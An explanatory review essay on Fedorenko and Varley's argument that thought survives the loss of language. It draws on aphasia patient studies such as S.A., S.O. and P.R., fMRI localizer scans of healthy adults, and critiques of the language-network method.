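# Fedorenko and Varley on aphasia as evidence that language is not thought

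## What the 2016 review claims

Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language through brain damage, most often a stroke. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can barely speak, write, read or understand speech. Which other abilities they lose bears on the old question of whether people think in the language they speak. In *Language and thought are not the same thing*, a review in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*, Fedorenko and Varley (2016) argued that many kinds of thinking survive the near-total loss of language, and that healthy people do not use the brain's language areas for that thinking.

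Evelina Fedorenko is a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who scans healthy brains. As an undergraduate she took a class with the linguist Noam Chomsky and liked the idea that people use language to think, but she told The New York Times (2024) that the lack of evidence for it puzzled her. She later looked for a brain region that handles nested structure both in sentences and in other complex thought, but told Scientific American that no such region exists. Her co-author, Rosemary Varley, is Professor of Acquired Language Disorders at University College London. According to Cambridge Language Sciences' *Annual Symposium speaker profile*, Varley's research covers aphasia after stroke, dementia, and the part language plays in non-verbal thinking.

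### Aphasia and the language network

Aphasia is a disorder of language, not speech. A person who can't control their mouth and tongue may still be able to write a letter. In global aphasia, speaking, understanding speech, reading and writing all fail. A writer in Nautilus asks readers to imagine waking up at forty with no words for the objects in the room, unable to read a phone screen, and hearing a helper's speech only as a murmur.

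Agrammatism is the loss of the ability to build or understand sentences, though people with it often still know some single words. Researchers test for it with reversible sentences such as "The man killed the lion", in which only grammar shows who did what to whom. Someone with agrammatism may know "man", "lion" and "killed" but still have to guess who killed whom.

Grammar matters here because many theorists think language lets people combine separate concepts into new, complex thoughts, the kind of account that *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* sets out to test. Grammar does the combining in a sentence. If it also does the combining in thought, a person without grammar should have serious difficulties well beyond conversation. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, point to evidence that people labelled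 as having "agrammatism" have not lost grammar alone. This does little harm to the present argument, which requires people who have lost grammar but still holds if they have lost other parts of language too.

The language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people, that respond when a person understands or produces language. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev describe it as responding to speech, print and sign, and to both word meanings and sentence structure. It is distinct from the Broca's area and Wernicke's area of older textbooks. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) hold that Broca's area supports planning speech movements, that Wernicke's area supports perceiving speech sounds, and that neither is sensitive to meaning.

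The network's exact position varies from person to person, so researchers have to find it in each volunteer. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The volunteer spends a few minutes reading sentences and then strings of nonwords such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". The frontal and temporal areas that respond more strongly to the sentences are that person's language network. Researchers call this scan a language localizer.

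### Why a spared ability counts for more than a lost one

A dissociation is a case in which a person loses one ability and keeps another. An association is a pattern across patients in which two abilities tend to be impaired together. Neuropsychologists usually consider dissociations stronger evidence.

If people with aphasia do badly on logic puzzles, logic may need language, or the stroke may also have damaged nearby tissue that people use for logic. The second explanation is a serious one because a stroke can damage adjacent areas that have different functions. People usually recover fairly quickly from damage confined to a small part of the language network, and long-lasting aphasia typically takes extensive damage. The people with the worst language therefore tend to have large lesions, which makes them more likely to have lost some other ability too. Across a group, poor language would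 correlate with poor reasoning even if the two relied on separate parts of the brain.

A dissociation is stronger evidence than a joint impairment. If one person with no working grammar solves the puzzles, then solving them cannot require it. Fedorenko and colleagues call joint impairments "neither surprising nor informative" because these systems lie so close together in the brain.

The neurologists Henry Head and Kurt Goldstein read the associations differently, holding that the trouble in aphasia extends beyond language. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?* reports that Head traced it to a defect in the purposeful use of symbols. On this view, language and some forms of reasoning fail together because both rest on a more general ability. Since an association fits Head's view as well as it fits collateral damage, associations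 alone are a poor basis for choosing between them.

Evidence from dissociations has several weaknesses. A patient may have more language left than the tests detect, or may solve a puzzle in a way that healthy people never do. The brain may also have reorganised itself in the years since the stroke. A single patient shows what is possible, but not necessarily what is typical. The language test may also have been harder than the reasoning test, so that moderate damage of any sort would impair performance on it first. The usual answer to this last problem is to look for people with the reverse pattern, good language and poor reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues report in their 2024 article on communication that such people exist. The two patterns together make a double dissociation, but refuting the claim that a particular kind of thinking *needs* language only requires showing that it survives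 the loss of language.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the 2016 review is short enough to set out in full:

1. If a kind of thinking needs language, a person who loses language should lose that kind of thinking too.
2. If healthy people use language for a kind of thinking, their language network should be active while they do it.
3. For a number of kinds of thinking, neither prediction holds.
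4. So those kinds of thinking neither depend on language nor use it.

In MIT's *What is language for?*, Fedorenko makes both points more casually. She says the brain's machinery for language is "not really engaged when we think", and that if you take it away, thinking "can go on just fine".

The patient studies and brain scans complement each other. Patients with aphasia can show that a task is possible without language, but people with intact brains may do it differently. Scans can show which areas healthy people use during the task, though an active area may not be necessary for it.

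In the review's abstract, Fedorenko and Varley support the third step with two lists. People with global aphasia can add and subtract, solve logic problems, think about another person's thoughts, appreciate music and find their way around. Healthy adults strongly engage their language areas when they understand a sentence, but not when they do arithmetic, hold information in working memory, suppress an automatic response or listen to music. Only arithmetic and music are on both lists, so the abstract gives just one kind of evidence for each of the other abilities, such as patients for logic and brain scans for working memory.

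Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) combined scans of healthy adults with tests of two people with severe aphasia. The team, which included Fedorenko and Varley, concluded that linguistic representations are "neither utilized nor required" for logical reasoning. This is the 2016 review's two-part conclusion applied to a single kind of thought.

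The first conditional premise is hard to dispute because it more or less spells out what "needs" means. The second assumes that people's knowledge of language is located in the language network. Otherwise, a quiet network would not show that they aren't using language. There is decent evidence for this, since the network responds to language in every medium, in both understanding and production, and to words as well as grammar. But the assumption is empirical, and someone who thinks that important parts of language lie elsewhere in the brain can dispute it.

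Fedorenko and Varley claim in the abstract only that "many aspects of thought" do not depend on language. By 2024, Fedorenko and her co-authors had extended this conclusion to every form of thought that researchers had tested.

The kinds of thinking that seem most likely to need language are also the hardest to test in people with global aphasia, who cannot follow a task given in words. Kean and colleagues faced this problem with syllogisms, the textbook form of deductive argument. They gave verbal syllogisms to healthy volunteers in the scanner, but had to give the patients puzzles made of shapes. It would be even harder to find a wordless test of whether someone can weigh up a clause in a contract.

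### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson sort theories of how language matters to thought by how much of thought they cover, whether they treat language as necessary or merely useful, whether the important features belong to all languages or only some, and whether the effect comes in childhood or lasts into adult life. Judging the 2016 review requires distinguishing four claims.

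The boldest claim about language's role in thought is that adults *need* language to think, or to think in some particular way. This is the claim that evidence from global aphasia can refute.

A more modest claim is that adults *use* language to think, whether or not they have to. Many people add up a bill under their breath but could do it silently. The title of the study of event semantics similarly describes the language network as "recruited but not required". The network responds to some degree when healthy people judge the meaning of pictured events, yet people with severe aphasia manage the same sort of task.

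Another claim is that language *helps* people think faster or more accurately. A person who sees nine objects can reduce them to the word "nine", which is easier to keep in mind. Fedorenko and colleagues accept this example but reply that the numeral 9 would work just as well, and that people process numerals without the language network. The claim is hard to test in patients. If language merely helps, people with aphasia should on average reason somewhat worse, but the same would be true if their brain damage extended beyond the language network.

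Much of the research on how language shapes the mind concerns this milder kind of influence. The review *Neurolinguistic Relativity* concludes that "language and thought are intrinsically bound together". One of its examples is the psychologist Gary Lupyan's proposal that learning a category's name changes how people perceive its members. Despite its wording, the review's conclusion doesn't contradict Fedorenko and Varley, because a name could sharpen perception in everyone who knows it without being necessary for arithmetic or logic.

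The last claim is that people need language to *acquire* certain ways of thinking. Someone who has a stroke at fifty has already had five decades of conversation, and usually some schooling. If language helped that person develop the ability to reason, the ability might well survive the loss of language. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2026) stresses that much of what people know goes beyond their own experience and reached them through language. Kean and colleagues state that their research does not address the role of language in acquiring logical concepts or learning to reason in childhood. The same holds for any study of people who lost their language as adults.

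### The view that thought is inner language

The opposing view, that language is thought, is old. Plato called thought "a silent inner conversation of the soul with itself". *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* points out that many people notice an inner dialogue running alongside their thoughts, which makes the view appealing. Psychologists call this dialogue inner speech. The fact that it accompanies thinking does not establish whether it contributes to thinking.

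Anna Ivanova, who studied language in the brain as a graduate student at MIT, collects some later versions in the McGovern Institute's *Can we think without language?* (2019). They differ in what they claim. Oscar Wilde called language "the parent, and not the child, of thought", which reads most naturally as a remark about where thought comes from. Thought could still survive the loss of language if that were true. For Bertrand Russell, language serves "to make possible thoughts which could not exist without it". That covers only some thoughts, and it could mean that people need language for them throughout life or only while learning. Ludwig Wittgenstein's "the limits of my language mean the limits of my world" is more sweeping and much harder to test experimentally.

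An opposing tradition is about as old. Kean and colleagues trace it to Aristotle, who held that speech and writing differ between peoples while the mental acts behind them are the same for everyone. A modern relative is the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that people think in an inner code, building complex thoughts out of simpler parts much as they build sentences out of words. Most arguments for this code take it to be distinct from English or any other spoken language. Dupre (2020), in *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?*, reports that some philosophers and linguists now find it less implausible that the two are the same, because modern linguistic theories differ so much from the view of language behind the older arguments. The structural resemblance between thoughts and sentences is weak evidence that they are the same, since computer programs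 and melodies also consist of small parts in nested arrangements, as Kean and colleagues note.

Fedorenko had Chomsky in mind as her modern opponent from the start, and his position is easy to caricature. In an interview published in *The Psychology of Language and Thought* (Chomsky and Rieber, 1983), he described language as one "mental organ" among several, beside the capacities for number, music and recognising faces, each with its own properties. Fedorenko draws a similar picture from brain scans. In an undated video transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, he says that language and thought do not look the same on introspection, and that people seem to have many kinds of thought they can never put into words.

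Yet Chomsky also argued, from the 1960s on, that people use language for reasoning. The New York Times quotes him as writing that where there is a severe deficit of language "there will be severe deficit of thought". Unlike Plato's or Wittgenstein's statements, this one implies that patients with global aphasia should fail badly at reasoning, even on problems that contain no words.

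## What people with severe aphasia can still do

Some of the strongest evidence against that prediction comes from three men identified only by their initials. S.A., a retired police officer, lost most of his language at 45, after an infection inside his skull damaged an artery that supplies the left side of the brain. S.O., a former university professor with advanced knowledge of mathematics, had a stroke, as did P.R. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) measured how much language each man had left and then gave them a long series of arithmetic problems.

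### How much language was left

To test grammar, the researchers had each man match spoken reversible sentences to one of two pictures. Half the sentences were passive, so someone who always took the first noun as the actor would score 50 out of 100, the same as by guessing. S.A. scored 49, S.O. 32 and P.R. 38. With written sentences they scored 42, 43 and 49. S.O. did not understand the spoken sentences, and his 32 is lower than guessing would normally produce, so he may have misinterpreted them in some consistent way.

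The three men could hardly speak. P.R. named one of 60 pictures aloud, and the others named none. S.A. named 24 in writing, P.R. two and S.O. none. P.R. had some stock phrases, such as "I can't" and "every day", but none of the men could form a new clause.

The three men still knew many words. Each matched 60 or 61 of 66 spoken words to the right picture, where guessing would give 16 or 17, and they did better than chance at judging whether two words meant the same thing. S.O. also correctly judged whether 35 of 40 written sentences were grammatical. Fedorenko and Varley's phrase "near-total loss of language" is a little too strong for these three. Baldo and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, suspect that such patients may also have kept their inner speech, and would rather test people who fail even at single words. The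 men's results are therefore better evidence that people can think without sentences than that they can think without words.

### Arithmetic

Arithmetic might plausibly rely on grammar because the two share structure. Swapping the nouns in "The man killed the lion" changes who dies, just as swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer. Both also allow nesting, such as a clause within a sentence or a bracketed expression within a calculation. Varley and colleagues gave the men problems with these features, written in numerals. The men could jot down intermediate steps but had no calculator.

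| Test | Out of | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division | 20 | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Adding and subtracting fractions | 30 | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| Subtraction in both orders (59 − 13, 13 − 59) | 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in both orders (60 ÷ 12, 12 ÷ 60) | 40 | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Endless series of numbers between two values | 30 | 30 | 29 | 19 |
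| Sums with brackets | 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The subtraction and division problems given in both orders are the closest match to the reversible sentences. Men who could not work out from a sentence who killed whom nearly always subtracted or divided in the right order, even when the answer was negative or a fraction.

The men's scores on problems with brackets were less impressive, but they evidently understood what the brackets were for, because few of their errors came from ignoring them. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), for example, the bracket comes first, so the answer is 36 ÷ 6, or 6. Someone who ignored the bracket and worked from left to right would get 12 × 2, or 24. S.A. got 19 of the 64 items wrong, but only 4 of those errors came from working left to right. S.O. made one such error and P.R. two. The study had no comparison group, so it is unknown how often healthy men of their age would make mistakes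 on these problems.

For the endless series, the men had to write a number bigger than 1 and smaller than 2, then a bigger one that was still below 2, and so on for ten numbers. The experimenters added gestures to the instructions, which according to Scientific American's *Math without Words* were hand movements for "bigger" and "smaller" and a flash of the eyebrows for "but". On one series S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, raised the last digit to get 2.997 and 2.999, and then went back to adding nines. Because he used more than one method, he was probably not relying on a memorised trick. P.R. managed only 19 of his 30 numbers.

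Two of the men, S.A. and S.O., probably weren't doing the sums in number words, even though number words don't need grammar. When S.A. heard a number between 20 and 100, he picked out the right numeral only 46 per cent of the time. S.O. understood only 67 per cent of written number words up to twenty. Both were perfect with numerals in that range. If they had calculated in words, errors like these should have spoiled their arithmetic. This argument doesn't work for P.R., who understood number words well. Scientific American reports that the men couldn't understand the written words "seven minus two". That overstates the loss, since S.A. and P.R. matched every written number word up to twenty with its numeral.

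Varley and colleagues suggest that adults may have separate systems for the structure of sentences and the structure of sums, or a single system for both that survived in these men but was cut off from language. On either explanation, people can do a sum without first turning it into a sentence. The researchers limit this claim to adults and allow that number words, and perhaps grammar, help children learn mathematics.

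P.R. failed at one task that involved structure. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes an attempt to teach him an artificial grammar in which every run of A's had to be followed by an equally long run of B's. He did not learn the rule, though he rejected some of the strings that broke it, probably by counting. The strings were sounds, and patients did somewhat better in a later version with coloured shapes, so some of the difficulty may have been with hearing.

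### Causes and other people's beliefs

Arithmetic has its own notation, which the men could still read. It is much harder to ask someone without grammar why a car crashed or what another person believes. Varley and the psychologist Michael Siegal tested S.A. on both kinds of question in 2000.

Researchers used picture cards to test whether S.A. could identify causes. Adams explains that one card showed a car that had hit a tree, with an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe to its right, and S.A. had to point to the likely cause. The word "Why?" appeared on three practice cards, and he then did 15 more without further instructions. He also scored at the 84th percentile on a standard intelligence subtest in which people arrange shuffled pictures into a story.

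Beliefs were harder to ask about. In a false-belief task, the participant knows something that another person doesn't and has to work out what that person will wrongly believe. For example, S.A. might see that a pillbox held buttons, then have to indicate what someone who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. The researchers first taught him what two cards meant. They showed him a card with a thought bubble and the word "think" while he guessed how many balls were in a bag, then a card with the word "really" while he counted them. They could then use the cards to show whether they were asking about a belief or a fact.

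S.A. made some mistakes on these tasks but scored well above chance. M.R., a man with similar grammatical losses after a stroke, answered all five questions correctly in a study that Varley, Siegal and a colleague published in 2001. He also scored at the 64th percentile for causal reasoning and picture stories. The five-question test was short, and if each question had two possible answers, a person guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right.

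A later case is more informative about grammar. One theory holds that sentences containing another sentence, such as "He thinks that the box is empty", play a special role in how children come to understand false beliefs. Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient*, tested P.H., who had trouble with these sentences. He was almost perfect on ordinary false-belief tasks and could also do second-order ones, about what one person thinks another believes. Siegal and colleagues (2001), in *Mind over grammar*, point to studies of deaf children which suggest that knowing grammar is not enough for this kind of reasoning.

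The experimenters asked many of their questions in English, which is awkward for the argument. Adams asked Varley how patients could answer sensibly unless they understood the questions, and whether understanding them didn't require language. Varley replied that getting the tasks across took a great deal of gesture and drawing. Adams still thinks a patient might represent the task to himself in language. That is possible, but it is hard to see what kind of sentence a man who cannot tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man" could use to work out that someone else has a false belief.

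In *Communicating without a functioning language system*, Willems and colleagues (2011) had people play a game that involved no questions, on a grid of nine squares. One player knew where both players' tokens had to end up, and had to show the other using only the movements of his own token. According to Adams, a patient called S.T. succeeded about 80 per cent of the time in either role. To succeed, he had to invent signals his partner would understand and work out what his partner's signals meant.

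### Hidden rules and matrix puzzles

In *Science without grammar* (2009), Varley asked whether forming and testing hypotheses requires language. Kean and colleagues investigated a version of this question with S.A., by then 78, and G.S., a 50-year-old man who had had a stroke two years earlier. Neither could reliably understand reversible sentences.

The main task was inductive, so the men had to find a general rule from examples. They saw a list of numbers and what it had turned into, and had to write down what a new list would become. One rule was to reverse the list, so that 8 6 became 6 8. Others were to add 2 to every number, remove repeats, or move the first three numbers to the end. The men learned whether each answer was right before they saw the next list. They had up to 14 lists to find each rule, and four correct answers in a row counted as solving it.

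S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar age, who each tried ten rules. G.S.'s result is clearer, because the methods section lists three sets of ten rules for S.A. and the main text gives no reason for scoring him out of 25. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that the patients could also convey the rules through gestures or sketches, so they had more than a vague sense of the right answer.

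To test deduction, Kean and colleagues replaced the syllogisms with matrix puzzles from a standard intelligence test. Each puzzle is an array of geometric patterns with one missing, and the person picks the missing one from five options. S.A. solved 25 of 30 and G.S. solved 26. Those scores are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, which would put S.A. in roughly the top 1 per cent and G.S. in the top 4 per cent. Nobody knows how they would have scored before their brain damage. They may have done even better then, but they are still far better at these puzzles than most people with intact language.

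Matrix puzzles are an imperfect substitute for syllogisms because they mix induction with deduction. People have to guess the pattern and rule out the options that break it. In Kean and colleagues' scans of healthy adults, the two tasks also engaged different brain areas. The evidence from patients is therefore strong for induction but weaker for deduction, and the team calls for purely deductive tasks without words.

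### Music and finding the way

The evidence on music has become much better since the 2016 review. In 1965, the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria and his colleagues described a composer with aphasia, whom researchers still cite as someone who lost language but kept music. It is hard to generalise from a composer, because he has spent a lifetime training his musical ability.

Chen, Affourtit and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *The human language system does not support music perception*. They played 180 melodies, some containing a sour note that broke the rules of Western tonal music, and asked which were well formed. S.A. got 170 right, P.R. 161 and a third patient, P.P., 176, while 45 healthy people averaged 156.5. None of the three patients could make the equivalent judgement about sentences. On a second 30-item test of the same ability, P.R. and P.P. made no mistakes and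 S.A. made three, while healthy people averaged two.

The patients did better on some musical tests than on others. P.P. scored only 18 out of 30 on two other tests that involve comparing melodies, not much better than guessing. Chen and colleagues don't report healthy people's scores on those tests, and they acknowledge that some earlier studies found subtle musical deficits in aphasia. They have good evidence that a person can hear musical structure without grammar, but the review makes the broader claim that people with global aphasia "appreciate music".

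The evidence is weakest for navigation. Fedorenko and Varley write that people with global aphasia successfully navigate their environments, but the relevant patient study, by Bek, Varley and colleagues, was about spatial reorientation, which is how people who have lost their bearings work out which way they are facing. Navigation also includes tasks like planning a route across an unfamiliar town, which takes memory and foresight.

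### How few patients there are

Adams says that Varley and her colleagues had tested fewer than ten patients. He does not think this defeats their argument, because they were looking for a counterexample.

Some support also comes from outside Varley's group. In 1973 Glass, Gazzaniga and Premack studied seven people with global aphasia who could not tell "A hits B" from "B hits A". They taught the patients a system of paper symbols that Premack had used with primates. Teaching the symbols for "same" and "different" took about a month. Most of the patients went on to learn a symbol for "not" and short strings such as "Andrea stir water", which they could produce and understand with about 80 per cent accuracy. The patients could also sort pictures into animals and plants, or edible and inedible things. These results suggest that their concepts were intact, but they also make it hard to treat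 such patients as having no language at all. Glass and his colleagues concluded that the patients kept some "primitive linguistic functions".

Larger studies are possible, but mostly with people whose aphasia is milder. Boston University's *Theory of Mind Deficits in People with Post-Stroke Aphasia* describes a study that gave wordless false-belief tasks to 44 people, most with mild symptoms. If such people reason well, they may be using the language they still have. Kean and colleagues say this is why they tested only two patients, since aphasia as severe as those patients had is rare.

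The small numbers matter more because the same people appear in several studies. S.A. and P.R. are also the two patients in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. S.A. alone has been tested on arithmetic, causes, false beliefs, melodies, pictured events, number rules and matrix puzzles. If his brain was unusual before his illness, or adapted unusually well afterwards, that would affect all seven sets of results. Adams reports that scans of patients doing calculations showed no wide reorganisation, which is some evidence against large-scale adaptation, at least for arithmetic. G.S. also did as well as S.A. only two years after his stroke, which left his brain far less time to adapt. S.A. had lived with aphasia for 33 years when he was tested on the number rules.

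## Whether healthy people use language areas to think

Even if S.A.'s brain never reorganised, his results can't show how healthy people normally reason. They may usually use language to reason even if they could do so without it. To find out, researchers have to scan healthy people while they think.

### Measuring one person's language network

Researchers first run a language localizer on each volunteer, then measure the same brain areas during another task. The localizer in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* showed sentences and strings of nonwords one item at a time, each for just under half a second. Volunteers pressed a button whenever a picture of a finger appeared, which helped keep them awake. The nonwords were pronounceable, so both conditions involved looking at letters and working out how they sound. Subtracting the response to nonwords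 from the response to sentences therefore leaves mostly the response to word meanings and grammar.

The researchers then searched six broad zones where language areas usually lie, which they had drawn from scans of 220 people. A scan divides the brain into cubes called voxels, here two millimetres across. In each zone, the team selected the 10 per cent of voxels whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to nonwords, and measured those voxels during the second task.

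Many earlier studies had instead lined up everyone's scans on a standard brain and averaged the activity at each point. If half the volunteers have language tissue at one point in the frontal lobe, and the other half have tissue there that responds to difficult problems of any kind, the average will show that point responding to both sentences and arithmetic, even though no volunteer has tissue there that does both.

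Because the two types of tissue are adjacent, this kind of mix-up is likely. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) scanned people individually and found patches that respond quite specifically to language, surrounded by patches that respond to many kinds of task.

### Arithmetic, memory, self-control and music

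Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011), in *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, applied the individual method to the abilities that researchers had most often said share the brain's language areas: arithmetic, working memory, cognitive control (which includes suppressing an automatic response) and music. The language areas showed little or no response to any of them. This resolved a conflict between evidence from patients, who could lose language and keep such abilities, and averaged scans, which seemed to put language and these abilities in the same places. The 2016 review lists the same four abilities for healthy adults.

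Later scans mostly show the same thing. *Distinct Neural Correlates of Linguistic and Non-Linguistic Demand* examined ten language regions on both sides of the brain. None responded more when a non-linguistic task got harder, and five responded less. In *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, sorting objects into categories produced about the same response as reading nonwords, and a far weaker one than reading sentences. Kean and colleagues cite similar findings for algebra, computer code, predicting how physical objects will behave and working out what other people think.

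### Logical reasoning

Kean and colleagues tested logic in the same way, using their own scans of 29 adults. All the volunteers did the localizer, and different subsets did the reasoning tasks. In the inductive task, they worked through eight lists of numbers, trying to find the rule. The experimenters then showed them the rule, and they applied it to two more lists. Comparing the two stages separates discovering a rule from applying it.

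The syllogisms came in an easier and a harder form. If any large block is blue, it is easy to conclude that this large block is blue, but harder to conclude that a block that isn't blue can't be large. In the matrix puzzles, volunteers picked the odd one out of four patterns, and they could solve the easy version almost at a glance.

| Comparison | Volunteers | Change in the language network's response | Statistically reliable? |
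|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences over nonwords | 29 | 1.55 | Yes |
| Finding a rule over applying it | 17 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Harder over easier syllogisms | 23 | −0.04 | No |
| Harder over easier matrix puzzles | 17 | 0.15 | No |

Finding a rule raised the network's response only about a sixth as much as reading sentences did, and the response was no higher than for nonwords. Applying a rule hardly raised it above its resting level.

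The syllogism results are harder to interpret because volunteers had to read the problems. The language network responded strongly to both the easier and the harder ones. If people use language for simple deductions as well as difficult ones, subtracting one response from the other would hide it. Kean and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the network responded about as strongly to ordinary sentences of similar length that contained no logic. The result also held when they replaced the content words with nonsense ("If the tep is ag"). Volunteers were slower and less accurate on the harder problems, so those problems did require more reasoning, but the language network did not respond more strongly to them.

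The multiple demand network is a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that become more active as many kinds of task get harder. Kean and colleagues located it in each volunteer with a memory task that involved keeping track of four or eight squares on a grid. The network responded strongly to finding rules and to the harder matrix puzzles, but not to the harder syllogisms. The researchers searched the whole brain and found several other frontal and parietal areas, distinct from both this network and the language network, that did respond to the syllogisms.

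These scans could still miss a brief use of language because they measure blood oxygen, which changes slowly. Kean and colleagues accept that electrodes inside the skull might pick up short bursts of activity that a scanner can't.

### An exception: who did what to whom

Judging pictured events engages the language network. Anna Ivanova and colleagues, including Fedorenko and Varley, showed 21 healthy adults line drawings of two people interacting, such as a police officer arresting a criminal or the reverse, and asked whether each event was plausible. Both versions contained the same pair, so recognising the characters wasn't enough to answer. In a control task of similar difficulty, the volunteers said whether the drawing was drifting left or right.

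All six language areas responded more when participants judged the plausibility of pictured events than when they did the control task, even though the pictures contained no words. Sentences describing the same events produced a stronger effect.

Ivanova's team then gave S.A. and P.R. the plausibility task and a second task, in which they had to say whether a sentence matched one of the drawings. Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent on either task.

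| Task | S.A. | P.R. | Healthy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pictured event plausible? | 91.0% | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Does the sentence match the picture? | 60.8% | 46.4% | 98.3% |

Both men could still judge the pictures with most of their language areas destroyed, which is why the study's title calls the network "recruited but not required". They did less well than healthy people, though, and P.R. scored three standard deviations below the healthy average. The team suggests that language may give healthy people an extra clue, since "is arresting" follows "cop" more often than it follows "criminal". P.R.'s brain damage may also have affected something besides language.

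It isn't clear why the network responds to pictures. Volunteers may have been silently describing them, which would mean that healthy people do use language for this kind of thinking. Ivanova's team raises this possibility but gives reasons to doubt that silent description is the main way people do the task. People don't usually name pictures in their heads unless a task calls for it, and they can only put a picture into words after they have understood it. Alternatively, the language areas may help process meaning whether or not it comes from words, in which case the network isn't purely for language. Either explanation is compatible with the claim that people don't *need* language to think, but the response to pictures is an exception to the claim that they don't *use* their language areas.

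### Is the localizer circular?

All these scans depend on the localizer finding the right tissue. Drijvers, Small and Skipper called the method tautological in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), a letter responding to Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev's *The language network as a natural kind* (2024). They argued that the method defines the language network as whatever responds to connected language, then tests those same areas for a preference for language. They also objected to averaging over many voxels and many different linguistic processes. When researchers look at particular processes separately, such as different syntactic forms, they wrote, activity spreads across the whole brain. Drijvers and her co-authors think the supposed network is a set of hubs that coordinate different regions in different situations. They find it implausible that the network would understand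 a text if someone cut it out and kept it alive in a vat.

The charge of circularity is weak for thinking, because choosing voxels that respond more to sentences than to nonwords doesn't guarantee that they won't respond to arithmetic. The method can also find language areas active during a nonverbal task, as it did with the pictured events. But the choice of comparison does affect what counts as language, and the method would miss an area that contributes to conversation but doesn't respond more to sentences than to nonwords.

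Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published a reply in the same journal, and Fedorenko (2025) also answered in posts on Bluesky on the day the letter appeared. She agreed that many parts of the brain respond to language, and pointed out that a large part of the review deals with them. She denied that the method averages over tens of thousands of voxels, since a language region contains only tens of voxels, and these respond consistently to language. She also wrote that voxels in the network respond only to linguistic input, even when they are tuned to particular meanings. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the study of pictured events, which she co-authored.

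A better answer to the charge of circularity is to find the network without a localizer. Stanford University's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026) describes how Cory Shain and Fedorenko did this with 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people. They grouped brain areas whose activity rose and fell together, regardless of what the person was doing. One of the resulting networks responded strongly to language and to little else. When they excluded all the data from language tasks, they still found a very similar network in each person. Braga, DiNicola and colleagues, a team without Fedorenko, had already used the same principle in *Situating the left-lateralized language network* (2020) to identify a candidate network from patterns of connected activity.

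Drijvers and her co-authors have a stronger case that language extends beyond this network. MIT's *The brain’s language network is more extensive than previously thought* reports that Fedorenko's group scanned more than 700 people and found 17 further regions that seem to be involved in language. Some are in the cerebellum and hippocampus, and together they take up only about 5 per cent of the brain. Fedorenko had often seen activity outside the usual areas early in her career, but MIT reports that she felt discouraged from including it in her papers. Kean and colleagues took their language measurements from five areas on the left, and a lack of response there doesn't show that all 17 of the other regions were inactive too.

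### Keeping people's words busy

Verbal interference experiments test whether healthy people think less well when they have to use language for something else at the same time. Researchers give people a verbal task, such as repeating syllables, while they work on a problem. If they do worse on the problem, they may have been using language to solve it. Adams cites a 2005 study by Baldo and colleagues, who reported worse problem-solving when people had to shadow speech (repeat it as they heard it).

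Doing any two things at once is hard, so Kean and colleagues want studies to compare the verbal task with a second distracting task that involves no words and is just as difficult when people do it alone. The verbal task should disrupt people's work on the problem reliably more than the wordless one. Researchers should also show that the wordless task can disrupt something else, since otherwise it may be too weak a distraction. Kean and colleagues say many studies don't meet this standard.

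Fedorenko and Varley have a further objection that better controls wouldn't fix. Repeating syllables or single words mainly occupies areas for producing and perceiving speech, which are separate from the language network. If the repetition disrupts reasoning, people may have been using the sounds of words to keep track of things, without using grammar or meaning to reason. A negative result is also limited, because someone who reasons well while repeating "ba, ba, ba" may still have the language network free to help.

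Kean and colleagues conclude that no interference study has given unambiguous evidence that people think with words or grammar. They allow that words may help people think by storing partial results, as digits or a diagram on paper would.

### What might carry thought instead

Fedorenko called the language network "basically a glorified parser" in an interview quoted by the McGovern Institute (2025) and said thinking happens outside it. If so, thoughts must take a form other than language.

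One candidate is the language of thought, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975. His arguments were mostly theoretical. He argued that animals and babies think without speaking, and that a child learning a first language must already have something in which to form guesses about it. Adams argues that global aphasia provides the missing empirical support. If thought has its own code, people who lose their language should keep the features that Fodor ascribed to thought. They should be able to build new thoughts from familiar parts and nest one thought inside another. Their thought should also be systematic, so that anyone who can think that the man killed the lion can also think that the lion killed the man.

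Adams finds nesting in the patients' sums with brackets, and systematicity in the game where S.T. signalled with his token. The drawings of the police officer and the criminal seem a better example of systematicity, because S.A. and P.R. had to tell apart two events that differed only in who did what to whom.

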